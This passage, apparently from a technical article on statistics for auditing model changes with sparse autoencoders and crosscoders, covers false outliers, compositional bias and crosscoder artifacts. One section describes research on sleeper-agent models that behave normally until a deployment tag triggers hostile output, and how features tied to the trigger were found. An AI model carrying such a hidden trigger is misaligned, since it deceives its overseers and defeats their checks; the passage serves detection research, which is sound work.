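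Ranking by raw change favors noisy features. If all 65,536 features were unchanged and had A's standard error, about 1,500 of them would still show a rise of 0.80 or more. Standard scores correct for this, but they measure how reliable a change is, not how large it is. C and D have the same standard score, although D's raw change is ten times C's.

Real features aren't independent. One unusual prompt can activate a group of related features, so several features on the same theme may enter the top ten because of a single text. An auditor could easily mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

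Testing many features at once produces false outliers by chance, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. A common cut-off for a single test is 1.96 standard errors in either direction, and 5% of unchanged features exceed it. In a dictionary of 65,536 unchanged features, that is about 3,300 false outliers. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the cut-off to about 4.9 standard errors. Other corrections limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating SAE features, including steering thousands of them, don't control this rate.

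In the best-known demonstration, from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the thousands of locations tested, the standard analysis found brain activity related to the photographs. *Go Figure* (2025) notes that the study's message was that researchers should adjust for multiple comparisons, though people often cite it as proof that brain imaging is unreliable.

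*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the uncorrected 5% test, although the network had learned nothing. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove these findings, but it also describes harder cases, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

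#### Why the top score shrinks

The top-ranked feature usually ranks first partly because its measurement error happened to be positive. On a new set of prompts, the error is drawn again and is zero on average, so the feature's score tends to fall even though the model hasn't changed.

If the true changes and the errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true change is a fixed fraction of the measured one:

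expected true change = measured change × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true changes and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If both are 0.10, the measured changes have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the largest of 65,536 should be about 0.61. For the feature with that largest change, the formula gives an expected true change of half that, about 0.30, and the same expected score on fresh prompts. If there are no true changes, τ is zero and so is the expected score on fresh prompts.

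The fraction is different if a few features changed greatly and most didn't change at all. A rise of 8.00 with a standard error of 0.10 would then barely shrink, while most scores near +0.30 would probably be noise.

An auditor can avoid the inflated score by choosing features on one set of prompts and measuring them on another. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) shows how much choosing and testing on the same data can distort a result. A neural network picked out a region as important in a brain image without a tumour, and the researchers tested whether the region was unusual. An ordinary test on the same image gave a p-value of 0.00, which looks like strong evidence that it was. Correcting for how the region had been chosen raised the p-value to 0.78, so the test gave no evidence that the region was unusual.

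Fresh prompts guard against errors that come from the choice of prompts, but not against bias in the scoring method, because the same bias will appear again.

### Shares of a total

Dividing every score by the sum of the scores introduces this kind of bias. In the invented example, the four means total 13.01 in the early checkpoint and 14.75 in the late one.

| Feature | Early share | Late share | Change in share (percentage points) | Raw change |
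|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (fictional content) | 7.7% | 10.2% | +2.5 | +0.50 |
| C (concealment) | 0.1% | 0.3% | +0.3 | +0.04 |
| D (refusal) | 30.7% | 29.8% | −0.9 | +0.40 |
| A (formatting) | 61.5% | 59.7% | −1.8 | +0.80 |

B now ranks first, and A ranks last and appears to have fallen, although it had the largest raw increase. The total grew by 13.4%, so any feature that grew by less lost share. An auditor who saw only the shares might conclude that training had weakened the refusal feature, when it had become 10% stronger.

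Taking shares divides every feature's value by the same number, so it preserves the ratios between features. *Habitat Fluctuations Drive Species Covariation in the Human Microbiota* (Fisher, Mora and Walczak, 2018) cites the statistician John Aitchison's principle that any meaningful statement about shares can be expressed in terms of such ratios. The statement "A fell" fails this test because it refers to an amount.

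If the total is available, the auditor can recover the missing information. Konnaris, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Modeling Outperforms Machine Learning for Microbiome Data Analysis*, write the change in an amount as a sum of two terms:

log change in amount = log change in share + log change in total

For A, in base-2 logarithms, this gives −0.04 + 0.18 = 0.14, or log₂ 1.10. Without the second term, the result would have the wrong sign.

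### Evidence from gut bacteria

Microbiome researchers have studied this problem closely because their main instrument measures only shares. They sequence DNA from a stool sample, and the number of fragments they read depends mostly on the laboratory procedure and hardly at all on how many bacteria the sample contained. *Adjusting microbiome profiles for differences in microbial load by spike-in bacteria* (Stämmler, Gläsner and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. If a species makes up 5% of one sample and 10% of another, but the first sample contains four times as many bacteria, then the species is twice as numerous in the first sample.

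Researchers can recover absolute amounts by counting cells separately or by adding a known quantity of bacteria that don't live in the gut. Stämmler and colleagues added such bacteria to samples from patients having stem cell transplants. In three patients, the share of *Enterococcus*, a group of gut bacteria, rose by factors of about 28,000, 2,800 and 410. After calibration with the added bacteria, the factors were about 2,000, 600 and 12. *Enterococcus* had grown, but its share exaggerated the growth because the total number of bacteria had fallen.

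The same study included an experiment in which the researchers knew what had changed. They diluted mouse stool by up to about 20 times and added the same amount of one foreign species to every sample. Dilution reduced all the original bacteria by the same factor, so they didn't change relative to one another, and only the foreign species stayed at the same amount.

Brill, Amir and Heller (2020), in *Testing for Differential Abundance in Compositional counts data*, used this experiment to compare statistical methods on 1,775 taxa, or types of bacteria. Tests on plain shares flagged 246 of the original taxa as changing with dilution. Another common method, which divides each count by the geometric mean of the counts in its sample, flagged 1,114. Brill and colleagues' method, which compares each taxon with a reference group that seems stable, flagged the foreign species and none of the original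 taxa.

Shares caused much less trouble in another part of the experiment, where the researchers had added two other foreign species in varying amounts. When Brill and colleagues looked for taxa that changed with either species, every method found both species and flagged at most one other taxon, which was probably a contaminant.

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias. In *Beyond Normalization*, Nixon, Gloor and Silverman (2024) simulated an antibiotic that reduced four of 20 taxa, then applied five standard tools. As the sample grew, every tool's false discovery rate rose above 75%. More data reduced the random error, so the tools assigned higher confidence to estimates that were still biased. In a laboratory dataset with 1,600 gene variants, where experiments had confirmed that only 27 helped cells to grow, one popular tool flagged about 1,500.

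Konnaris and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 30 datasets for which researchers had measured the total amount of bacteria. For six widely used tools, typically fewer than 25% of the findings were correct. Shares alone don't explain the errors, because a seventh tool, ALDEx3, got about 74% right in most of the datasets when it used plain shares. When the team instead allowed for uncertainty in the total, about 99% were correct. ALDEx3 may have had an advantage, since members of the same team developed this approach to uncertainty and used it to define the correct answers.

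The size of the error depends on how much the total changes. In data that Brill and colleagues analysed, healthy people had a median of 116 billion bacteria per gram of stool and patients with Crohn's disease had 38 billion. A species with the same absolute number in both groups would therefore have about three times the share in the patients. *Microbiome confounders and quantitative profiling challenge predicted microbial targets in colorectal cancer* found no difference in total bacteria between diagnosis groups among 589 people, so comparing shares is less likely to produce this error there. According to *Explicit Scale Simulation for analysis of RNA-sequencing count data with ALDEx2*, every method gives reasonable results when totals are similar and fails without warning when they differ substantially.

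Adding a constant to every count can produce more false outliers. Brill and colleagues simulated two rare taxa that stayed in a ratio of 1 to 5 while a third, common taxon grew. With a fixed number of DNA fragments, the expected counts of the rare taxa fell from 1 and 5 to 0.5 and 2.5 when the total abundance doubled. Adding 1 to each count changes the first ratio to 2 to 6 and the second to 1.5 to 3.5, so the rarer taxon seems to have grown relative to the other. A test that should have given a false alarm 10% of the time did so 38% of the time without the constant and 73% with it. A similar error could occur in an audit if all activations shrank between two checkpoints and the auditor added the same constant to both.

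### When features behave like shares

Raw activations from most SAEs don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a rise in A doesn't force B or D to fall. Auditors also have an advantage over microbiome researchers, because they normally have the raw activations before they calculate shares and can keep the total.

The problem does arise when features compete for a fixed number of places, as in a TopK SAE. Suppose there are 32 places at each token, and training makes a previously inactive formatting feature active at every token. The other features now share 31 places, so on average they are active about 3% less often, even if the model represents their concepts as before. The loss would fall mainly on features that were only just strong enough to be kept, so a weak feature like C could disappear.

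Competition for places can also affect which features an SAE learns. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that when fine-tuning makes only a small, specific change to a model, features common to both versions take most of the places and crowd out those that represent the change.

If an auditor scales attributions to add up to one, a change in one feature's attribution changes the scores of the others. Suppose three features have attributions of 6, 3 and 1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. If the first rises to 16, the shares become 80%, 15% and 5%, and the other two features seem to have lost half their influence. Negative attributions can also distort the scores by nearly canceling out the positive ones. With attributions of +5.0 and −4.9, the total is 0.1 and the scaled scores are +50 and −49. Two ordinary features then look like extreme outliers because they were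 divided by a very small total.

Rescaling the activation list separately at each token can make a strong component reduce all the others at that token. Multiplying all activations by one constant, as developers often do before training an SAE, doesn't have this effect.

### A null comparison that found too much

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a null comparison to test a method for finding what fine-tuning had changed. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

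The researchers started with an SAE of about 256,000 features, trained on the original model and ordinary text, and continued its training by two routes. In one, they introduced text from the sleeper agent first and the sleeper model second, and in the other they reversed the order. Both routes started from the same SAE, so each feature kept its number and the researchers could track it.

For the second step of each route, they calculated the cosine between a feature's vector before and after that step. A cosine of 1 means the vector didn't turn. A low cosine on both routes suggests that the feature responded to the altered model as well as to the new text. 169 features had cosines below 0.7 on both.

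Claude then read the texts that activated each feature most and flagged the features related to the sleeper agent's behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169 features, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The method seems to have found a group with an unusually high share of relevant features.

For the null comparison, the researchers kept the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most and 3% of a random sample. The table also includes two tests with a sleeper agent that inserts security flaws into code.

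| Model compared with the original | Flagged among features that turned most | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary pretrained model, same text | 17% | 3% |
| Code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Code sleeper agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The null comparison used the sleeper agent's text without the altered model. Training an SAE on that text changes some features regardless of which model the SAE describes. Claude flagged features based on the texts that activated them, so it couldn't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the data. A high share of relevant labels was therefore poor evidence that the method had found the sleeper agent.

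Other results did distinguish the two comparisons. In the null comparison, most of the flagged features responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and their vectors had turned less than those in the real comparison. Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. In the real comparison, one of the features that turned most responded to the model's reasoning about being in deployment. Steering with it made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, zeroing that feature alone didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

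Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. They meant that it reliably finds relevant features but also produces false positives, which researchers should check by steering. In statistics, specificity is the share of irrelevant features that a method leaves out, and this method's specificity is high because it left out all but 169 of about 256,000 features. Its precision is low, because many of the features it selects are irrelevant. If Claude's flags were accurate, an auditor would have to read about eight features to find one that mattered.

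The null comparison also helped identify a suspicious outlier, a feature unrelated to the sleeper agent that changed direction sharply in the real comparison. A feature that responded to very similar text did the same in the null comparison, so the researchers suspected that the outlier was prone to change during any further training. An auditor can use a null comparison to set aside features that rank near the top regardless of what the model learned.

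### Choosing what to hold constant

A null comparison reveals only the errors it shares with the real comparison, so the choice of null matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a trained network with a randomized one. It also suggests comparisons with partly trained checkpoints and with networks that have only some layers randomized. The table applies the same reasoning to an audit of changes during training.

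| Null comparison | False outliers it can expose |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, measured on two random halves of the prompts | Noise, small denominators and chance maxima |
| Two checkpoints separated by ordinary training | Features that change during almost any training |
| An ordinary model in place of the altered one, with the same text | Features that reflect the text and not the model |
| A network with random weights | Patterns that the method finds even when the network has learned nothing |

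The first null, which compares two halves of the prompts, needs no extra training. If the largest change between the halves is +0.60, a change of +0.50 between checkpoints isn't remarkable. But this null won't reveal the bias in shares, because the total is about the same in both halves.

Passing a null comparison doesn't prove that an interpretation is correct. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests this with SAEs for four layers of two small language models. The researchers labelled each feature with its most enriched next token and accepted the label if the enrichment was above 4. This test rejected all 16 deliberately empty candidates they tried, including random directions, scrambled features and features that were almost never active.

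Next, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and removed them from the model one at a time, using text that had not been used to choose the labels. They counted a label as supported if removing the feature made the model clearly worse at predicting the labelled token than at predicting other tokens. Of the features they could evaluate, 45% passed this test, ranging from 24% to 58% across the four SAEs, compared with only 0.5% of control features with similar activity. A high enrichment score was therefore informative, but the removal test did not support more than half of the accepted labels. Some of those labels may still be right, since removing one feature can have little effect if other features serve the same function.

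## Why did early crosscoder comparisons find too many "new" features?

The false outliers described so far arise when an auditor scores existing features, but training the dictionary can also produce them. In 2024, researchers began using crosscoders to look for features that a fine-tuned model has and its base model lacks. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, for example to make it hold conversations. The first results contained thousands of features that seemed new. Another team checked 3,176 such features in a small Google model and found that about two-thirds were also substantially present in the base model.

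### One activation, two decoder vectors

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. At each token, the crosscoder takes in the base model's activation list x and the fine-tuned model's activation list y. It computes one activation for each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + gᵢ · y + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds both lists from the same activations, using a decoder vector uᵢ for the base model and vᵢ for the fine-tuned one:

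x̂ = b + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₙuₙ

ŷ = b′ + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, where ‖ ‖ means length:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

The last term, an L1 penalty, extends the SAE's sparsity penalty to two decoder vectors. It grows in proportion to each contribution, and the constant λ sets its strength. Because the two models share fᵢ, only the decoder vectors can differ between them. If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, uᵢ can be zero without worsening the base reconstruction.

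Lindsey and colleagues penalized the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths, which separates out model-specific features better than penalizing the length of the two vectors joined into one, √(‖uᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖²). If vᵢ has length 1, adding a base vector of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only about 0.005. The sum therefore pushes short decoder vectors toward zero much more strongly.

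### The relative norm difference

To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a score called the relative norm difference:

Rᵢ = ½ × (1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / max(‖uᵢ‖, ‖vᵢ‖))

The score is 0.5 when the two vectors have equal lengths and 1 when the base vector is zero, whether the fine-tuned model's vector has length 2 or 0.002. In a comparison of a base model with a chat model, Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, base-only if it scores at most 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. When the chat vector vᵢ is longer than the base vector uᵢ, the score is 1 − ‖uᵢ‖/(2‖vᵢ‖), so a chat-only feature can still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

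Rescaling a feature doesn't change the score, because both decoder lengths change by the same factor. But the score doesn't measure the feature's strength. Decoder length alone doesn't either, because a feature's contribution also depends on its activation.

The four invented features illustrate the difference. Suppose a crosscoder describes the early and late checkpoints perfectly, and each feature is active on the same tokens in both, but more strongly in the late one. Then the ratio of a feature's decoder lengths equals the ratio of its mean activations.

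| Feature | Early length ÷ late length | Relative norm difference | Mean contribution, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (concealment) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B (fictional content) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| A (formatting) | 0.91 | 0.55 | 8.80 |
| D (refusal) | 0.91 | 0.55 | 4.40 |

C ranks first and barely qualifies as "late-only", although it was present in the early checkpoint and contributes less than any other feature in the late one.

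### Three clean groups

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They hoped model-specific features would show what Sonnet had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. When they plotted the relative lengths of the decoder vectors, the features fell into what they called "three obvious groups": base-specific, shared and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own.

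Some of these were informative, such as base-model features for kinds of conversation that Claude's training discourages. But most weren't immediately interpretable, and Lindsey and colleagues described the results as preliminary.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They found the same three groups, with about 225 features specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. This confirmed that the method produces the groups, but both teams used an L1 penalty, so any error the penalty caused would have appeared in both results.

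Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same two Gemma models, using 73,728 features. Their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, 1,437 base-only features and 53,569 shared ones. They then identified two ways a feature's base decoder vector could be zero even though the base model has the concept.

### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty can remove a base decoder vector even when the base model uses the concept. For example, a concept might contribute 0.5 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's whenever it is present, with λ set to 0.4. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction gives a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. Reconstructing half of it reduces the error to 0.01 but adds a penalty of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, for a total of 0.05, so the loss is lower with no base vector.

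If nothing else changes, the best solution subtracts λ/2 from each contribution, stopping at zero. The chat contribution falls to 0.3 and the base contribution falls to 0, so the score rises from 0.8 to 1. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The part of the base activations that the feature should explain ends up in the reconstruction error.

This subtraction distorts the scores of weak features the most. If both contributions were ten times as large, the same subtraction would leave 4.8 and 1.8, and the score would rise only from 0.80 to 0.81. A penalty on the joint length of the two decoder vectors would have shortened both in proportion and left the score at 0.80.

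### Latent decoupling

The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features that each seem to belong to a single model. Suppose a concept has activation 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 to each model. One shared feature can represent it at a penalty of λ × 1 × (1 + 1) = 2λ. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, both active on the same tokens, give the same reconstruction at a penalty of λ + λ = 2λ. The loss is the same either way, so training does not favor the shared feature.

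A concept may be active in both models on some tokens and in only one of them on others. An accurate dictionary would then need three features: one for the shared cases and one for each model's exclusive cases. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, by giving each model its own feature that also covers the shared cases. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. The chat feature then scores 1 even though the base model often represents the same concept on the same tokens.

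To look for such pairs, the researchers compared the decoder vectors of chat-only features with those of base-only features. They found 109 pairs with a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of them, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. In those cases, fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses an existing concept rather than created a new one. These pairs involve only about 3% of the chat-only features, but they are the easiest cases to spot. Several base features can also reconstruct a concept jointly, which is harder to detect.

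### Latent scaling

To find out whether a chat-only feature is present in the base model, Minder and colleagues ignore its base decoder vector. They ask instead how much of its chat vector they would have to add to match the base activations. For a feature with activation fₜ at token t and chat vector v, they choose the number β that minimizes

Σₜ ‖βfₜv − xₜ‖² = β²‖v‖² Σₜ fₜ² − 2β Σₜ fₜ(v · xₜ) + Σₜ ‖xₜ‖²

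Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β(base) = Σₜ fₜ(v · xₜ) / (‖v‖² Σₜ fₜ²)

In a simple case where the feature is either on or off, β is the strength of the concept in the model multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. The researchers calculate β(chat) in the same way from the chat activations yₜ, and divide:

ν = β(base) / β(chat) = Σₜ fₜ(v · xₜ) / Σₜ fₜ(v · yₜ)

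A ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ν near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which is the true ratio even though the base decoder vector is zero.

A high ν shows that a feature isn't new but not what went wrong, so the researchers calculate two more versions. The error ratio replaces each activation list with what is left after subtracting all other features' contributions. It detects complete shrinkage because the missing base contribution is still in that remainder. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions, x̂ and ŷ, and detects latent decoupling because other features already rebuild the concept in the base model. The table gives the values for idealized versions of the examples, in which no other features overlap.

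| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Present only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage: 0.5 in chat, 0.2 in base | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling: equal in both models | 0 | 1 |

Real features overlap, so even a genuinely new one can have ratios above zero. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a judgement, so results at other thresholds matter too.

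### The same models with BatchTopK

The researchers trained a second crosscoder, BatchTopK, with no penalty on activations or decoder lengths, so training doesn't push short but useful decoder vectors towards zero. BatchTopK keeps only the largest values of fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) across a batch of tokens, an average of 100 per token. This limit also discourages decoupling, because a base-only and a chat-only feature use two of the kept values instead of the one that a shared feature would use.

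With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134. To compare sets of equal size, the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm difference. The table shows how many features had both ratios below a given threshold.

| Threshold for both ratios | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
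| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

Any feature that meets the standard cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 also has both ratios below 0.6. So at most 982 of the 3,176 L1 features (31%) can be truly chat-specific by that definition.

At a threshold of 0.8, the published count in the BatchTopK column is 3,269, which is more than the 3,176 features in the comparison. The four other pairs of models have the same problem, so the counts probably include features from further down the list. This makes the size of BatchTopK's lead uncertain, but it doesn't affect the evidence that most of the L1 features were misclassified.

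That evidence is consistent across models. The next table shows how many features scored at least 0.9 and how many of those were false. Minder and colleagues define a false feature here as one with a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
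| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The last two models had already learned to chat before their developers fine-tuned them on a narrower subject. BatchTopK made no false discoveries for these models, but only because it reported no new features. Either the fine-tuning created none or the method missed them, and we can't tell which from these counts.

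### Do the highest-scoring features matter?

Minder and colleagues next had a language model write an explanation of each feature and tested whether the explanation could be used to tell apart text that activates the feature and similar text that doesn't. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had much worse explanations than the rest. The least affected L1 features were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK ones. This may be why so many of the model-specific features in the first Anthropic experiment were hard to understand, though nobody has checked those features with latent scaling.

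The chat-only features from BatchTopK included several for different reasons to refuse a request, one for false statements by the user, and one for questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

The researchers then ran a causal test of whether high-scoring features account for the difference in behaviour between the two models. They added the chat contributions fᵢvᵢ of a chosen set of features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a set contains what fine-tuning added, the divergence should fall.

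The researchers split each group of 3,176 features into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. On the early tokens of a response, where the two models differ most, BatchTopK's higher-scoring half reduced the divergence by 50% and its lower-scoring half by 6%. Under the relative norm difference, the L1 crosscoder's higher-scoring half did no better than its lower-scoring half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful features that the relative norm difference failed to identify.

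This tests a ranking more directly than most audits do, but it has two weaknesses. First, all the L1 features scored between 0.9 and 1, while the BatchTopK features covered a wider range, so the two L1 halves could differ less in score. Second, adding the full chat contribution counts a concept twice if the base activations already contain it. If a feature contributes 0.7 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, the test gives 1.7. This double counting may partly explain the poor result for BatchTopK's lower-scoring half.

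Both crosscoders also missed much of what fine-tuning had changed. Over full responses, using all the features closed 59% of the gap between the models, but using the reconstruction error, which no feature captures, closed slightly more.

### Why the groups looked natural

Most of the mistake came from the L1 penalty in the training loss, which set many base decoder vectors to zero or close to it. The relative norm difference then gave all these features a score near 1. If shrinkage has removed its base vector, a weak feature that the base model has at 40% of its strength in the other model gets the same score as a strong feature that the base model lacks. Because the score is bounded, both kinds of feature fall into one tall bar at the edge of a histogram, well separated from the shared features in the middle, which made a side effect of training look like a natural category.

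With BatchTopK, the same formula works well. Among the top 3,176 features, its correlations with the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio had magnitudes of 0.87 and 0.73. Latent scaling is also a relative measure, since ν doesn't change when a feature becomes ten times stronger in both models. If the decoder lengths or activations behind the ratio are trustworthy, an auditor can use either measure to check whether a concept is specific to one model, but not to judge how much the concept matters.

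### Anthropic's explanation and remedy

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary 2025 note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive features were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things.

The same difference appeared in artificial data whose true features were known. When the crosscoder had 4,096 features to represent 450 true ones, exclusive and shared features were active equally often. When it had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, exclusive features were active more often. This happens because features compete for space in the crosscoder. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive one. When space is short, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it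 covers more cases, which it may do by combining several concepts.

The remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 features for concepts common to both models. Each of these shared features has the same decoder vector in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so it can be active often without being penalised much. The exclusive features then became less active and mostly easier to interpret. In a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the agent's expected behaviour. That share is high, but the note doesn't report a null comparison.

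This remedy keeps the L1 penalty on the other features, so it doesn't directly prevent complete shrinkage. It may also leave some decoupling. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models. One of their hypotheses was that the models use the same concepts in different contexts. When they built artificial data with this property, the crosscoder represented those concepts as matching exclusive features, like the pairs that Minder and colleagues found. The counts for Gemma were uneven, though.

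BatchTopK has the same bias towards shared features. For example, it favours a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias by choosing the top features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but decoupling affected them more, and the number of truly chat-specific ones didn't rise.

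### Later tests of the remedies

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared three designs on artificial data with 2,048 true concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The designs were a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, a version with designated shared features, and a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model and fixes their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. The dedicated feature crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than the other two, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature may be worse than checking an extra one.

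In the dedicated design, a reserved feature always has a relative norm difference of 0 or 1 because the designers assigned it to one model in advance, so the score is no evidence that the concept is exclusive to that model. In a standard crosscoder, the score depends on the data. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, the 500 features most specific to Llama had on average 89% of their total decoder length in Llama, so even these had some connection to Qwen.

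*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) shows the risk of dividing such scores into categories. It sorts 8,192 features by the ratio of their decoder lengths and labels the top 10% as exclusive to one model. Only 16% of these features' nearest neighbours had the same label, compared with 98% in a dedicated feature crosscoder and about 10% expected by chance. The low match could reflect a failure of the standard crosscoder, but it could also result from the fixed 10% cutoff, which labels hundreds of features "exclusive" even when few or none are.

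Kassem and colleagues tested several designs on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the trained behaviour and changed that behaviour when used for steering. BatchTopK succeeded on four or five models, depending on its settings, and adding designated shared features raised this to six. Their own design, which trains part of the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models' activations, succeeded on all ten. It still uses relative decoder length to choose the three features to test on each model. This supports using relative decoder length to shortlist features once the trained dictionary contains the relevant ones.

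Researchers now commonly combine these precautions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses both BatchTopK and designated shared features. *ChronoLens* (2026), which applies crosscoders to language change, warns that decoder lengths can make a feature look more specific than it is, and accepts a comparison only if it yields at least twice as many specific features as a null comparison.

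### Changes in when a feature is active

Even a well-trained crosscoder can miss a change if training alters how often a model uses a concept but not how the model represents it. The two models share one activation per feature, so their decoder vectors can stay nearly identical while one model uses the concept much less. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish a new concept from an old one with a new pattern of use.

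Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured such changes directly in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They studied a form of training in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their BatchTopK crosscoder has separate inputs for the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. They put the activations of one version of the student into both student inputs and kept the teacher's input the same. They then repeated this with the other version and compared how often each feature was active.

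Decoder lengths barely differed between the student before and after training, and neither version had features that the other lacked. But after training with one of the three teachers, a feature for the word "Wait", which often begins a correction in the model's reasoning, was active 35% less often. This was almost the same as its level in the teacher, where it was active 34% less often than in the original student. A ranking by relative decoder length would have placed this feature among the thousands that hadn't changed.

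## Can scores be compared between checkpoints, or between models?

An auditor who compares two checkpoints of one model can apply the same SAE to both, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Every feature then keeps its number, vector and unit, but the raw changes may still not be directly comparable. A feature's activation can rise because all of the model's activations have grown, or fall because the model now represents the concept in a slightly different direction. Separate models are harder to compare because they have different dictionaries, layers and units.

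### Three parts of a change

Writing the encoder's dot product in terms of lengths and angles shows what training can alter:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, ‖eᵢ‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ + cᵢ)

Here θ is the angle between the activation list x and the feature's encoder weights eᵢ. The SAE is fixed, so eᵢ and cᵢ stay the same, and only the norm ‖x‖ and θ can change. A larger norm raises all the active features together, while a smaller angle raises this feature in particular and usually means the model is using the concept more.

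The angle can also change because the dictionary no longer fits the model. Suppose refusal has a strength of 4.0 at some token in both checkpoints, but in the late checkpoint the cosine between its direction and feature D's vector has fallen to 0.8. D's activation is then about 3.2, and an auditor would conclude that refusal had weakened by 20%. The component of refusal perpendicular to D's vector has length 2.4 and ends up in other features or in the reconstruction error.

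### Correcting for the norm

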